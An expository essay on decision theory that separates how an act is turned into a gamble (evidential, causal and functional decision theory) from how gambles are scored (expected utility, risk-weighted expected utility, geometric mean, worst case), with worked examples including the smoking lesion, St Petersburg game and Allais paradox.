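# Scoring a gamble and supposing an act: two questions in decision theory

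## Two questions behind every risky choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose between acts when she does not know what their results will be. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent gives every possible result a number for how good it would be, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. She then takes the act with the highest total. Some philosophers doubt that this probability-weighted average is the right way to judge a risky option. Others accept the average but disagree about which probabilities to use for each act.

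*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass and to have fun, and studying is no fun. An *outcome* is a result described in enough detail to cover everything she cares about, and *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Her utilities are 5 for passing with fun, 1 for passing without it, −2 for failing with fun and −8 for failing without it. A *state* is a way the world might be that, together with her act, settles the outcome. The student takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her states and finds that not studying gives a better outcome in both. Decision theorists say that such an act *dominates* the alternative, and choosing the dominant act looks like about the safest principle there is.

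Her mistake is to ignore that whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. She should compare two *gambles*. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each (many writers call it a "lottery" or "prospect"). Studying gives her a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 0.1 chance of one worth −8, which averages 0.1. Not studying gives her a 0.2 chance of 5 and a 0.8 chance of −2, which averages −0.6. If she should choose the gamble with the higher average, she should study.

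That calculation had two steps, and changing either can change which act wins. A *supposition rule* turns an act into a gamble by specifying what to suppose different when one supposes the act, what to hold constant, and what may vary with the act. A *scoring rule* then ranks gambles by giving each a number (the "scoring rules" used to grade forecasters are something else). If the student keeps the same gambles but scores each by its worst outcome, not studying wins, −2 against −8. If she keeps the averages but uses the same probability of passing for both acts, not studying wins again, whatever that probability is. This was her original mistake.

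In general, the value of an act is the score of the gamble that the supposition rule assigns to it:

$$V(a) = F(\sigma(M, a))$$

Here $a$ is the act, $M$ is the agent's model of her situation (how likely things are, what causes what, who might be predicting her), $\sigma$ is the supposition rule and $F$ is the scoring rule. In the standard theory $F$ is *expected utility*, which for a gamble with probability $p_i$ of outcome $o_i$ is $\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$. We assume throughout that the agent knows her probabilities, which leaves out gambles with unknown odds, such as bets on Daniel Ellsberg's urns.

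### What to suppose when supposing an act

Studying is correlated with passing only because it helps the student pass, so nobody disputes her gambles. Disputes arise when an act is correlated with something it does not cause.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) assigns to each act the probabilities that the agent would give its outcomes if she learned that she does it. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, written $P(o \mid a)$ for the probability of outcome $o$ given act $a$. Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classical form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), thought of preferences as ranking items of news. An agent who follows EDT picks the act that she would be most glad to learn she had done.

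*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act using probabilities that reflect only what the act would bring about. Ordinary language already has both ways of supposing, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates them with an example from wartime history. Suppose that Germany *did have* nuclear weapons in 1944. It never used any, so something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped it. Now suppose that Germany *had got* nuclear weapons in 1944. Then Hitler would probably have used them, and the Axis might have won the war. EDT uses the first kind of supposition, in which a person adds a claim to her beliefs and revises the rest as little as she can. CDT uses the second, in which she keeps history as it was up to the moment in question, changes one thing and works out what would follow.

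Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the much newer *functional decision theory* (FDT) in their 2017 paper, *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent considers what would be true if its decision procedure produced a given act wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

A single model can give different gambles for the same act, depending on how the act is supposed. In the smoking-lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does not cause it. Say, for illustration, that the probability of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.01 without it, and that 60% of smokers and 10% of everyone else have the lesion, or 20% of people overall. The agent cannot tell whether she has it. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she values smoking at 1,000 units of utility and avoiding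 cancer at 1,000,000.

Under EDT, she asks what she would believe if she learned that she smokes. Her probability of having the lesion would be 0.6, so her probability of cancer would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.544. If she learned that she abstains, her probability of having the lesion would be 0.1, and her probability of cancer would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. Under CDT, the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2 whichever act she supposes, because smoking neither causes nor removes a lesion. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188 for both acts, which is the rate in the whole population.

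| Supposition rule | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she abstains | Expected utility of smoking | Expected utility of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.544 | 0.099 | 457,000 | 901,000 |
| CDT | 0.188 | 0.188 | 813,000 | 812,000 |
| FDT | 0.188 | 0.188 | 813,000 | 812,000 |

The rows have the same lesion, rates and scoring rule. Followers of EDT and CDT agree that smoking is harmless, but they match smoking with different gambles, so the EDT follower abstains and the CDT follower smokes.

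Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, and a person can usually notice her own desires. Once she feels the craving, she has all the evidence about the lesion that her behaviour could give her. Her probability of cancer is then the same for both acts, and she smokes. So the EDT row of the table holds only for someone who has no such inner evidence, or hasn't taken it into account. This limits the example, but perhaps doesn't save EDT in general. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, built a case that they think the tickle defence does not apply to. An artificial agent that trades shares faces a possible scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly, and who knows whether the scandal is real, sends a demand for 100 million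 only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Given that the message has arrived, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so under EDT the agent pays. Under CDT it refuses, since paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

CDT comes in several versions, and Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, finds that they differ mainly in how much they take to be settled about what would happen. The earliest version, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do this, that would result". This works only if there is always a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow's example is an offer to pay 100 dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how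 the coin would land, then "I would lose 99" and "I would lose 100" are both false and both get probability zero. A bet that is certain to lose then has value zero, no worse than declining it. The probabilities do not add up to one, so the supposition has not produced a gamble.

David Lewis and Skyrms avoided this by having the agent divide up the possibilities before taking averages. She divides them according to how things depend on her act, or according to which relevant factors lie outside her influence. In the smoking case there are two possibilities. Smoking is worth 101,000 with the lesion (probability 0.2) and 991,000 without it (0.8), so the weighted sum is 813,000, as in the table. Soares and Fallenstein reach the same supposition through Judea Pearl's causal graphs. They cut the arrow from the lesion to the act, set the act to "smoke", and recompute only what lies downstream of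 the act. Gallow shows that the philosophers' versions agree with one another given suitable assumptions about chance and counterfactuals, so we can treat CDT as one supposition rule with little harm.

FDT gives the same gambles as CDT here because a lesion does not work out what the agent will decide. The two theories give different gambles when someone else works out the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but their outputs are bound to match because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*. It does not hold between the calculators' colours, even if both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

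Two people who reason in exactly the same way are in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a million dollars; if both defect, each gets a thousand. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent who follows CDT treats the probability that her twin cooperates as the same whichever act she considers, so defecting is a thousand dollars better whatever that probability is. An agent who follows FDT supposes that if her reasoning ends in "cooperate", her twin's does too, so she compares a sure million with a sure thousand and cooperates. EDT also leads to cooperation, because an agent's own cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on what she expects the agent to do, has the same structure.

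Unlike CDT, FDT requires reasoning from logically impossible suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. If a procedure outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Their formula needs a graph of what depends on what as an input, and nobody has shown how to work out such a graph from observation. The FDT row in the table therefore rests on their judgement that lesions are unlike predictors in the way that matters, which is plausible but does not follow from the theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) have since defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but it remains contested. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, argues that the two sides disagree because Yudkowsky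 and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent who has it, whereas their opponents think that some situations make irrational people rich.

### Why the two questions look separate

The scoring question is by far the older of the two. In the 2016 survey *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces it to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal valued each player's position at its average payoff. A person who ranks money gambles that way is *risk-neutral*. Most people are *risk-averse*, which means they will accept a lower average payoff for less risk. For example, they would rather have 100 dollars for sure than an even chance of 50 or 150. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of a person's wealth instead of the money itself. In all of this work, the rules of the game fixed the gambles in advance.

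In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, then there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of the axioms, independence, requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third. The theorem takes gambles as given and doesn't cover how acts produce them, so a person could accept every axiom and still not know whether smoking comes with a 54% chance of cancer or a 19% one.

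Leonard Savage's 1954 theory starts from acts, which he defined as functions from states to outcomes. In his example, a cook making an omelet must decide whether to add a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking it in gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a ruined one if it isn't. The supposition question still arises when choosing the states. Savage's formula weights outcomes by the unconditional probability of each state, which gives sound advice only if the states are independent of the acts. In the student's case, they were not. For this reason Buchak counts Savage's theory as in effect a kind of causal decision theory.

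The question of how to suppose an act became explicit after Jeffrey replaced plain probabilities with conditional ones in 1965 and Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Gibbard and Harper answered it with a causal theory in 1978. Buchak observes that these changes "leave the basic structure of the theory intact", since one still scores an act by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding the results. She discusses departures from that structure in a separate part of the survey.

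James Joyce turned the observation into a theorem. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), proved a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern's general kind, leading from preferences to numbers, in which CDT and Jeffrey's theory both appear as instances of one conditional expected-utility theory. What separates them is the supposition under which one works out the expectation. On Joyce's view rival decision theories do not offer rival accounts of value. They are, in a line that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares claim the same status for FDT and write all three theories as one formula:

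$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)\,U(o_j)$$

The $x$ stands for what the agent has observed, and the hooked arrow is a placeholder for the supposition rule. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, CDT uses an intervention on the act, and FDT uses an intervention on the output of the decision procedure. The rest of the formula is the same for all three. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls the whole family "suppositional decision theories" and defines the value of an option as its expected value on the supposition that one selects it. In that definition, "expected value" answers the scoring question and "on the supposition" answers the matching question. Theories in the family disagree only about the matching.

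In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) also drew a similar but slightly different distinction, between a theory of which beliefs and desires a rational person may have and a theory of which acts she may choose given them. He rejected Jeffrey's system as a guide to choice, but argued that nobody, including causal theorists, can properly state a theory of choice without Jeffrey's account of desire. His main reason is that Jeffrey's equation gives a prospect the same value however one divides up the possibilities. Savage's equation is sure to do so only when the outcomes are detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about, which is rare in real decisions.

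Joyce's theorem shows that one can keep expected utility and change the supposition. Because every theory it covers scores gambles in the same way, it does not show that one can freely change the scoring rule while keeping the supposition fixed. Soares and Fallenstein make a broader claim, that the problems of decision theory arise "regardless of how preferences are encoded", but they make it in a footnote and assume von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences for the rest of the paper. One can apply any scoring rule to the gambles in the table and get a recommendation, but that does not show that every combination of scoring rule and supposition makes a sensible theory.

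Some recent work on decision theory claims that the two questions are different in kind but have linked answers. On this view, almost any pair of answers yields advice in a single choice, but requiring the agent to behave well in some particular respect rules out certain pairs, and which ones depends on the requirement. Dominance hints at this link. It appears to constrain only scoring, yet followers of CDT and EDT can accept the same wording of the principle and disagree about what it forbids. If the states in the smoking case are "cancer" and "no cancer", smoking is better by 1,000 in each. A follower of CDT accepts this argument for smoking because the states are causally independent of the act. A follower of EDT rejects it as a repeat of the student's mistake, because cancer is more probable given that the agent smokes.

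A third question is how choices at different times should fit together. An agent may make a plan, learn something, and then have to choose again. She could score the whole plan in advance and stick to it, or score the remaining gambles afresh. A scoring rule and a supposition rule together do not determine which she should do.

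## Three coin-toss gambles scored by five rules

In the St Petersburg game, one player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the other. The prize is one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The first toss adds ½ × 1 = ½ ducat to the average prize, the second adds ¼ × 2 = ½, and every later toss adds another half, so the average is infinite. Someone who scores gambles by their average payoff should therefore pay any price to play. Yet a player who pays 20 ducats profits only if the first five tosses all land tails, which happens one time in 32.

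The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The game is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738. Daniel's paper, translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, begins with a very poor man whose lottery ticket has an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Daniel thought the man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If so, the value of a gamble depends on how useful the money is to the person who gets it.

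Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. An extra ducat then adds ten times as much utility for someone with 100 ducats as for someone with 1,000. Adding up many such gains makes utility the logarithm of wealth, so doubling a person's wealth always adds the same amount of utility. Economists call a utility function like this *concave*, because it keeps rising but more and more slowly.

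To value a gamble, Bernoulli averaged the logarithm of the player's final wealth and then found the sure gain that would do equally well. If she starts with wealth $w$ and has probability $p_i$ of gaining $x_i$, that sure gain is

$$(w+x_1)^{p_1}(w+x_2)^{p_2}(w+x_3)^{p_3}\cdots - w$$

For a player who owns nothing else, the St Petersburg game is worth $1^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 4^{1/8} \times 8^{1/16} \cdots$, which is "two ducats, precisely". It is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, four to someone who owns 100 and six to someone who owns 1,000. Many modern versions double all the prizes, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a value of four dollars under logarithmic utility.

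Bernoulli used the same rule to explain insurance. A merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although his average loss without it is only 500. By Bernoulli's calculation, he should still buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles would benefit from selling it to him. Both gain in expected utility, even though the merchant loses money on average.

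The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar answer in 1728. He first suggested treating every sum above 2²⁴ ducats (about 17 million) as no better than 2²⁴, which brings the value of the game down to 13 ducats. He then tried making utility the square root of the prize. The average utility is then about 1.71, so the game is worth about 1.71², or 2.9, ducats.

A concave utility function does not by itself solve the problem because, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, one can raise the prizes enough to offset the slow growth of utility. With Bernoulli's logarithm, the expected utility is infinite again if each prize is the square of the one before (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on). Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the player's expected utility is still infinite if she gives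 the offer any chance of being genuine. Kenneth Arrow proposed an upper limit on utility, as in Cramer's first suggestion, which keeps every expected utility finite.

### Scoring the three options

Smaller gambles make it easier to compare scoring rules. Suppose a rescuer must choose one of three options and faces such a choice only once, since repetition would change the case. Option S saves 4 lives for certain. Option M saves 9 lives if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. Option L saves 16 lives on heads and none on tails. Nothing about the coin depends on her choice, so EDT, CDT and FDT agree on which gamble each option offers, and only the scoring is in dispute.

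The average number of lives saved is 4 for S, (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for M and (16 + 0)/2 = 8 for L. A rescuer who goes by the average chooses L.

If her utility is the square root of the number of lives, S has utility 2, M has (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and L has (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Since 2 is the square root of 4, each option is worth the same to her as saving 4 lives for certain, and she doesn't mind which she takes. A rescuer who looks only at the worst case scores S at 4, M at 1 and L at 0.

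The geometric mean of an even gamble is the square root of the product of its two outcomes. This gives √(4 × 4) = 4 for S, √(9 × 1) = 3 for M and √(16 × 0) = 0 for L. It is Bernoulli's formula for a player with no other wealth, so for a single gamble it is just expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. (That is no longer true of two-level rules such as Scott Garrabrant's, which take geometric means of averages.)

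The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of saving nobody brings the geometric mean down to 0. An option that saves a billion people with probability 0.999999, and otherwise nobody, would score below an option that saves one person for certain. Bernoulli's own rule rarely leads to this, because he counted a person's whole wealth, including a beggar's ability to beg, and held that only someone starving to death owns nothing. The rescuer's ranking reverses if she similarly counts 10 other people who are already safe. The geometric means become 14 for S, √(19 × 11) ≈ 14.5 for M and √(26 × 10) ≈ 16.1 for L, so L is now best and S worst. Counting the 10 extra people would not change the order under plain averages. Anyone using the geometric mean therefore has to say what goes into the total, and the answer is not obvious for lives.

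The fifth rule is *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), which Buchak developed at length in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) introduces it by writing ordinary expected utility in an unusual way. The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, because the agent is sure to do at least that well. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the probability of getting at least the better one. For M, with utility equal to lives, this gives 1 + ½ × (9 − 1) = 5, the same as before.

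Buchak's change is to put each of those probabilities through a *risk function* $r$ before multiplying. If the outcomes run from worst to best, with utilities $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, then

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r(p_j + \cdots + p_n)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

The function $r$ rises from $r(0) = 0$ to $r(1) = 1$, and it can differ from person to person. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, a half chance of an improvement gets a weight of only ¼. S scores 4 because it has only one outcome, M scores 1 + ¼ × 8 = 3, and L scores 0 + ¼ × 16 = 4.

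In the table, each score is the number of lives saved for certain that would be exactly as good as the option.

| Scoring rule | S (4 for certain) | M (9 or 1) | L (16 or 0) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 5 | 8 | L |
| Expected square root | 4 | 4 | 4 | All tie |
| REU, $r(p) = p^2$ | 4 | 3 | 4 | S and L tie |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 3 | 0 | S |
| Worst case | 4 | 1 | 0 | S |

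REU puts M last, which may look odd because M's outcomes are closer together than L's. For an even gamble, $r(p) = p^2$ gives the worse outcome a weight of ¾ and the better one ¼. With these weights, the sixteen lives L might save make up for the risk of saving nobody, but nine lives are too few to make up for M's risk of saving only one.

With $r(p) = p^2$, the REU of a gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. If the rescuer tossed L's coin twice and had to accept the worse result, she would save 16 people only if both tosses landed heads, which has a chance of ¼, so on average she would save 4. With M she would save 9 people with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾, which averages 3. This holds for any gamble because the worse of two draws reaches a given level only if both draws do, and the probability of that is the square of the probability for one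 draw. With $r(p) = p^3$, the score is the average of the worst of three draws, which is 2 for both M and L. Higher powers bring the score closer to the worst case.

REU can also give the original St Petersburg game a finite value without concave utility. With $r(p) = p^2$ and utility equal to ducats, the score is 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 + 1/64 × 4 + … = 1.5 ducats. But Menger's point still applies. If each prize is four times the one before, every step adds ¾ to the score, so the total is infinite.

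### Two reasons to avoid a gamble

Every rule in the table except the average makes the rescuer risk-averse, since she would rather save 8 lives for certain than take L, which saves 8 on average. Knowing that someone is risk-averse doesn't determine how she will choose between two particular gambles (Bonanno 2015). The square-root rule makes her indifferent between S and L, while the geometric mean makes her prefer S unless she counts the 10 people who are already safe.

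Standard economics explains risk aversion by concave utility. If each extra pound is worth less to a person than the last, then losing 100 pounds lowers her utility more than winning 100 would raise it, so she turns down an even bet. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds it strange to call this an attitude to risk. A person who loves the thrill of gambling might still get less out of her second million than her first, and someone else might value every penny equally but dislike not knowing what she will get.

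The difference matters more for lives than for money. A rich man plausibly gets little from another ducat, but the ninth person a rescuer saves has as much to lose as the first, and a square-root utility function assigns much less value to saving her. A rescuer who thinks that all the lives count equally, but is still reluctant to risk saving nobody, can't use that function to describe her reluctance. She can hold both attitudes under REU, with utility equal to the number of lives saved. A defender of expected utility can accept that the lives count equally and conclude that she should take L.

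Making the same improvement in two different gambles distinguishes the two kinds of caution. Suppose an option that would have saved 9 people on heads now saves 10. The 9 is the better outcome in M, where tails saves 1, but it would be the worse outcome in a gamble where tails saves 16. For someone with square-root utility, the improvement adds (√10 − √9)/2 ≈ 0.08 to expected utility in both gambles. For someone who uses REU with $r(p) = p^2$, it adds ¼ in M and ¾ in the other gamble. Under expected utility, the value of an improvement depends only on the outcome it improves and how probable that outcome is. Under REU, it also depends on how good that outcome is compared with the others in the gamble. This is why *Risk and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes attitude to risk on Buchak's theory as "a global property of entire gambles".

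In another review of *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed considers a person whose utility is equal to dollars and who can win or lose one dollar on a fair coin. With $r(p) = p^2$, the bet scores −1 + ¼ × 2 = −0.5, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it, although each extra cent matters to her as much as the last. Reducing her loss by 67 cents or increasing her winnings by two dollars would make the bet acceptable. A risk function can also score a gamble above its average. If $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$, a half chance counts as about 0.71, and the rescuer's option L scores about 11.3, compared with its average of 8.

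The rescuer's ranking of S, M and L would not show which kind of caution she has. Suppose she says S and L are equally good and M is worse, as under REU. She could be using expected utility with a different concave function, one that assigns 3 units of utility to each of the first four lives saved and 1 to each life after that. S then has utility 12, M has (17 + 3)/2 = 10 and L has (24 + 0)/2 = 12, which gives the same ranking. One would have to ask her about more gambles to find out.

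### What the utility numbers measure

So far we have written as if the rescuer's utilities existed before we applied any scoring rule, but not everyone thinks of utility that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes two views. On the first, utility is a real quantity, such as how strongly a person desires an outcome or how good she takes it to be. Maurice Allais, the French economist who became a leading critic of expected utility, held this view. On the second, utility is only a convenient representation of a person's preferences. Many decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century took this view, and contemporary economists usually do. The disagreement can extend to evidence, since someone who thinks utility is real may also think that a person can learn her own utilities by introspection, without looking at how she ranks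 gambles.

The second view grew out of a worry about measurement. *Preference*, an earlier chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains that economists such as Vilfredo Pareto saw people's choices as the only secure evidence for utility. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, then tea has the most utility for you and milk the least, but the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit your choices no better than 100, 0 and −8. This is a problem for a rule that averages utilities, because different numbers in the same order can change which gamble wins. The worst-case rule avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the outcomes.

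Von Neumann's solution was to look at choices between gambles. We pick two outcomes and give them any two numbers, as a temperature scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Say that saving nobody has utility 0 and saving 16 people has utility 1. We then ask the rescuer what chance of saving 16, with nobody saved otherwise, would be exactly as good as saving 4 for certain. If she says one half, saving 4 has utility ½. Once the first two numbers are set, her answers to such questions determine the utility of every other outcome.

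On this second view, "maximise expected utility" requires the rescuer to keep her preferences consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Many different attitudes to S, M and L are consistent with them, so she doesn't have to take L, even if she values all the lives equally. If she finds S and L equally good, that is part of what makes her utility for 4 lives half of her utility for 16. On the first view, the instruction is much more demanding. If the strength of her desire to save people really is proportional to their number, then she ought to take L, and she needs a reason why the average is the right way to combine those strengths. The representation theorem doesn't supply one without a further premise, which *Preference* states explicitly, that the function constructed from her choices is her true utility function.

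Von Neumann's method assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, which sounds circular. *Preference* replies that measuring anything we can't observe directly takes some such assumption, and that the method can fail. It fails for the rescuer who uses REU with $r(p) = p^2$ and counts all lives equally. For her, a probability $q$ of saving 16 people, with nobody saved otherwise, scores $16q^2$. A ¼ chance is as good as saving 1 for certain, a ½ chance is as good as saving 4, and a ¾ chance is as good as saving 9. The method therefore gives those three outcomes utilities of ¼, ½ and ¾, the same as for someone with square-root utility. With these utilities, M has an expected utility of ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½, the same as S, but she thinks M is worse than S. No other utilities fit her earlier answers, so no utility function makes her an expected-utility maximiser.

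Someone who takes utility to be a real quantity can still say that hers is the number of lives, and argue with her about the scoring rule. She can also be assigned utilities by someone who takes utility to be a summary of preferences. Ahmed reports that Buchak proved her own representation theorem, with weaker axioms, from which one can recover a person's utilities, probabilities and risk function together. Applied to the rescuer, it would give a utility equal to lives and $r(p) = p^2$. The utilities one infers from a person's preferences therefore depend on which scoring rule one assumes she is using, and the choice between the two rules depends on which axioms she ought to obey. Her ranking of M breaks the independence axiom.

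## Allais's two pairs of lotteries and the independence axiom

The rescuer whose risk function is $r(p) = p^2$ thinks M is worse than S. But if each of M's outcomes were replaced with an equally good chance of saving 16, she would think the resulting gamble was as good as S. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the whole gamble equally good.

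Independence is one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The others are less controversial here, since REU satisfies them too. A person must be able to compare any two gambles, even if only to find them equally good (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C (transitivity), and some mixture of A and C must be better than B and another worse (continuity). Independence requires that her preference between A and B stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. *Preference*, the textbook chapter on measuring utility, lists a fifth condition, reduction, under which a gamble with other gambles as prizes is as good as the one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities.

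A person meets these conditions if and only if she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function $u$. Any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking is $u$ multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

The proof constructs $u$ by von Neumann's method of measurement, and continuity guarantees that the method finds a number for every outcome. Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.95 for 1 million dollars and 1 for 5 million dollars, and she is offered an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. By independence, she can replace the 1 million with a 0.95 chance of 5 million without making the gamble better or worse. She then has a 0.89 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 0.9455 chance of 5 million. Every other gamble reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best prize, which equals the gamble's expected utility, and she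 prefers gambles with a bigger chance.

The swap works whatever else is in the gamble, and this makes the score linear in probabilities:

$$F(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,F(A) + (1-p)\,F(B)$$

Moving one percentage point of probability from 1 million to nothing therefore costs the same amount of expected utility in every gamble.

Savage needed a similar condition for acts, because his theory does not start from known probabilities. Under his *sure-thing principle*, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, a person's preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. He introduced the idea with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. As the student's mistake about studying showed, this reasoning is safe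 only if the election result doesn't depend on whether he buys. Allais's problem avoids this complication because the agent chooses between tickets in a fair draw that her choice neither affects nor predicts.

### The two choices

Allais presented his problem around the time of a 1952 Paris conference on risk and published it in 1953. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters replaced with 1 million and 5 million dollars. One can describe each of his four options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

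| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

People choose between A and B, then separately between C and D. Many take A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. Savage answered this way when Allais asked him. He later noticed that, within each pair, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option he takes, and that the other tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. He concluded that he had made a mistake and changed his second answer to C.

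No utility function fits A and D together. Preferring A to B means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring D to C means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ leaves $0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$, which contradicts the first result. The contradiction holds for any values of $u(0)$, $u(1)$ and $u(5)$, so making utility more concave or giving winning nothing a very low utility doesn't remove it.

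REU does allow the pattern. Let nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let $r(p) = p^2$. A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so A ranks above B. C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so D ranks above C. With the same utilities, expected utility ranks B above A (1.09 against 1) and D above C (0.20 against 0.11).

In both pairs, the riskier option offers a 10% chance of moving up from 1 million to 5 million, and this chance gets a weight of 0.01. The pairs differ in how much weight is lost because ticket 100 pays nothing. Between A and B, the chance of getting at least 1 million falls from 100% to 99%, which reduces its weight by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Between C and D, that chance falls from 11% to 10%, which reduces its weight by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. With this risk function, a person shows Allais's pattern if 5 million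 is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as 1 million. If it is worth five times as much, she takes B and D.

### How often people choose A and D

For decades, experimenters asked people to imagine that the prizes were real. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, while 7% broke the axiom in the opposite direction by choosing B and C. Everyone else chose consistently with expected utility. Results like these led most researchers to treat the pattern as robust and to develop many alternatives to expected utility.

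Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-examined the data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". In a follow-up paper, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), they report that Allais's pattern predominated over its reverse in 38 of the 81 experiments, the reverse predominated in 16, and neither did in the other 27.

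These totals show which way people break the axiom, but not how many people do. For instance, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller offered 79 students small imaginary prizes, and only four violated expected utility. All four chose A and D, so the experiment still counts as a case of the paradox.

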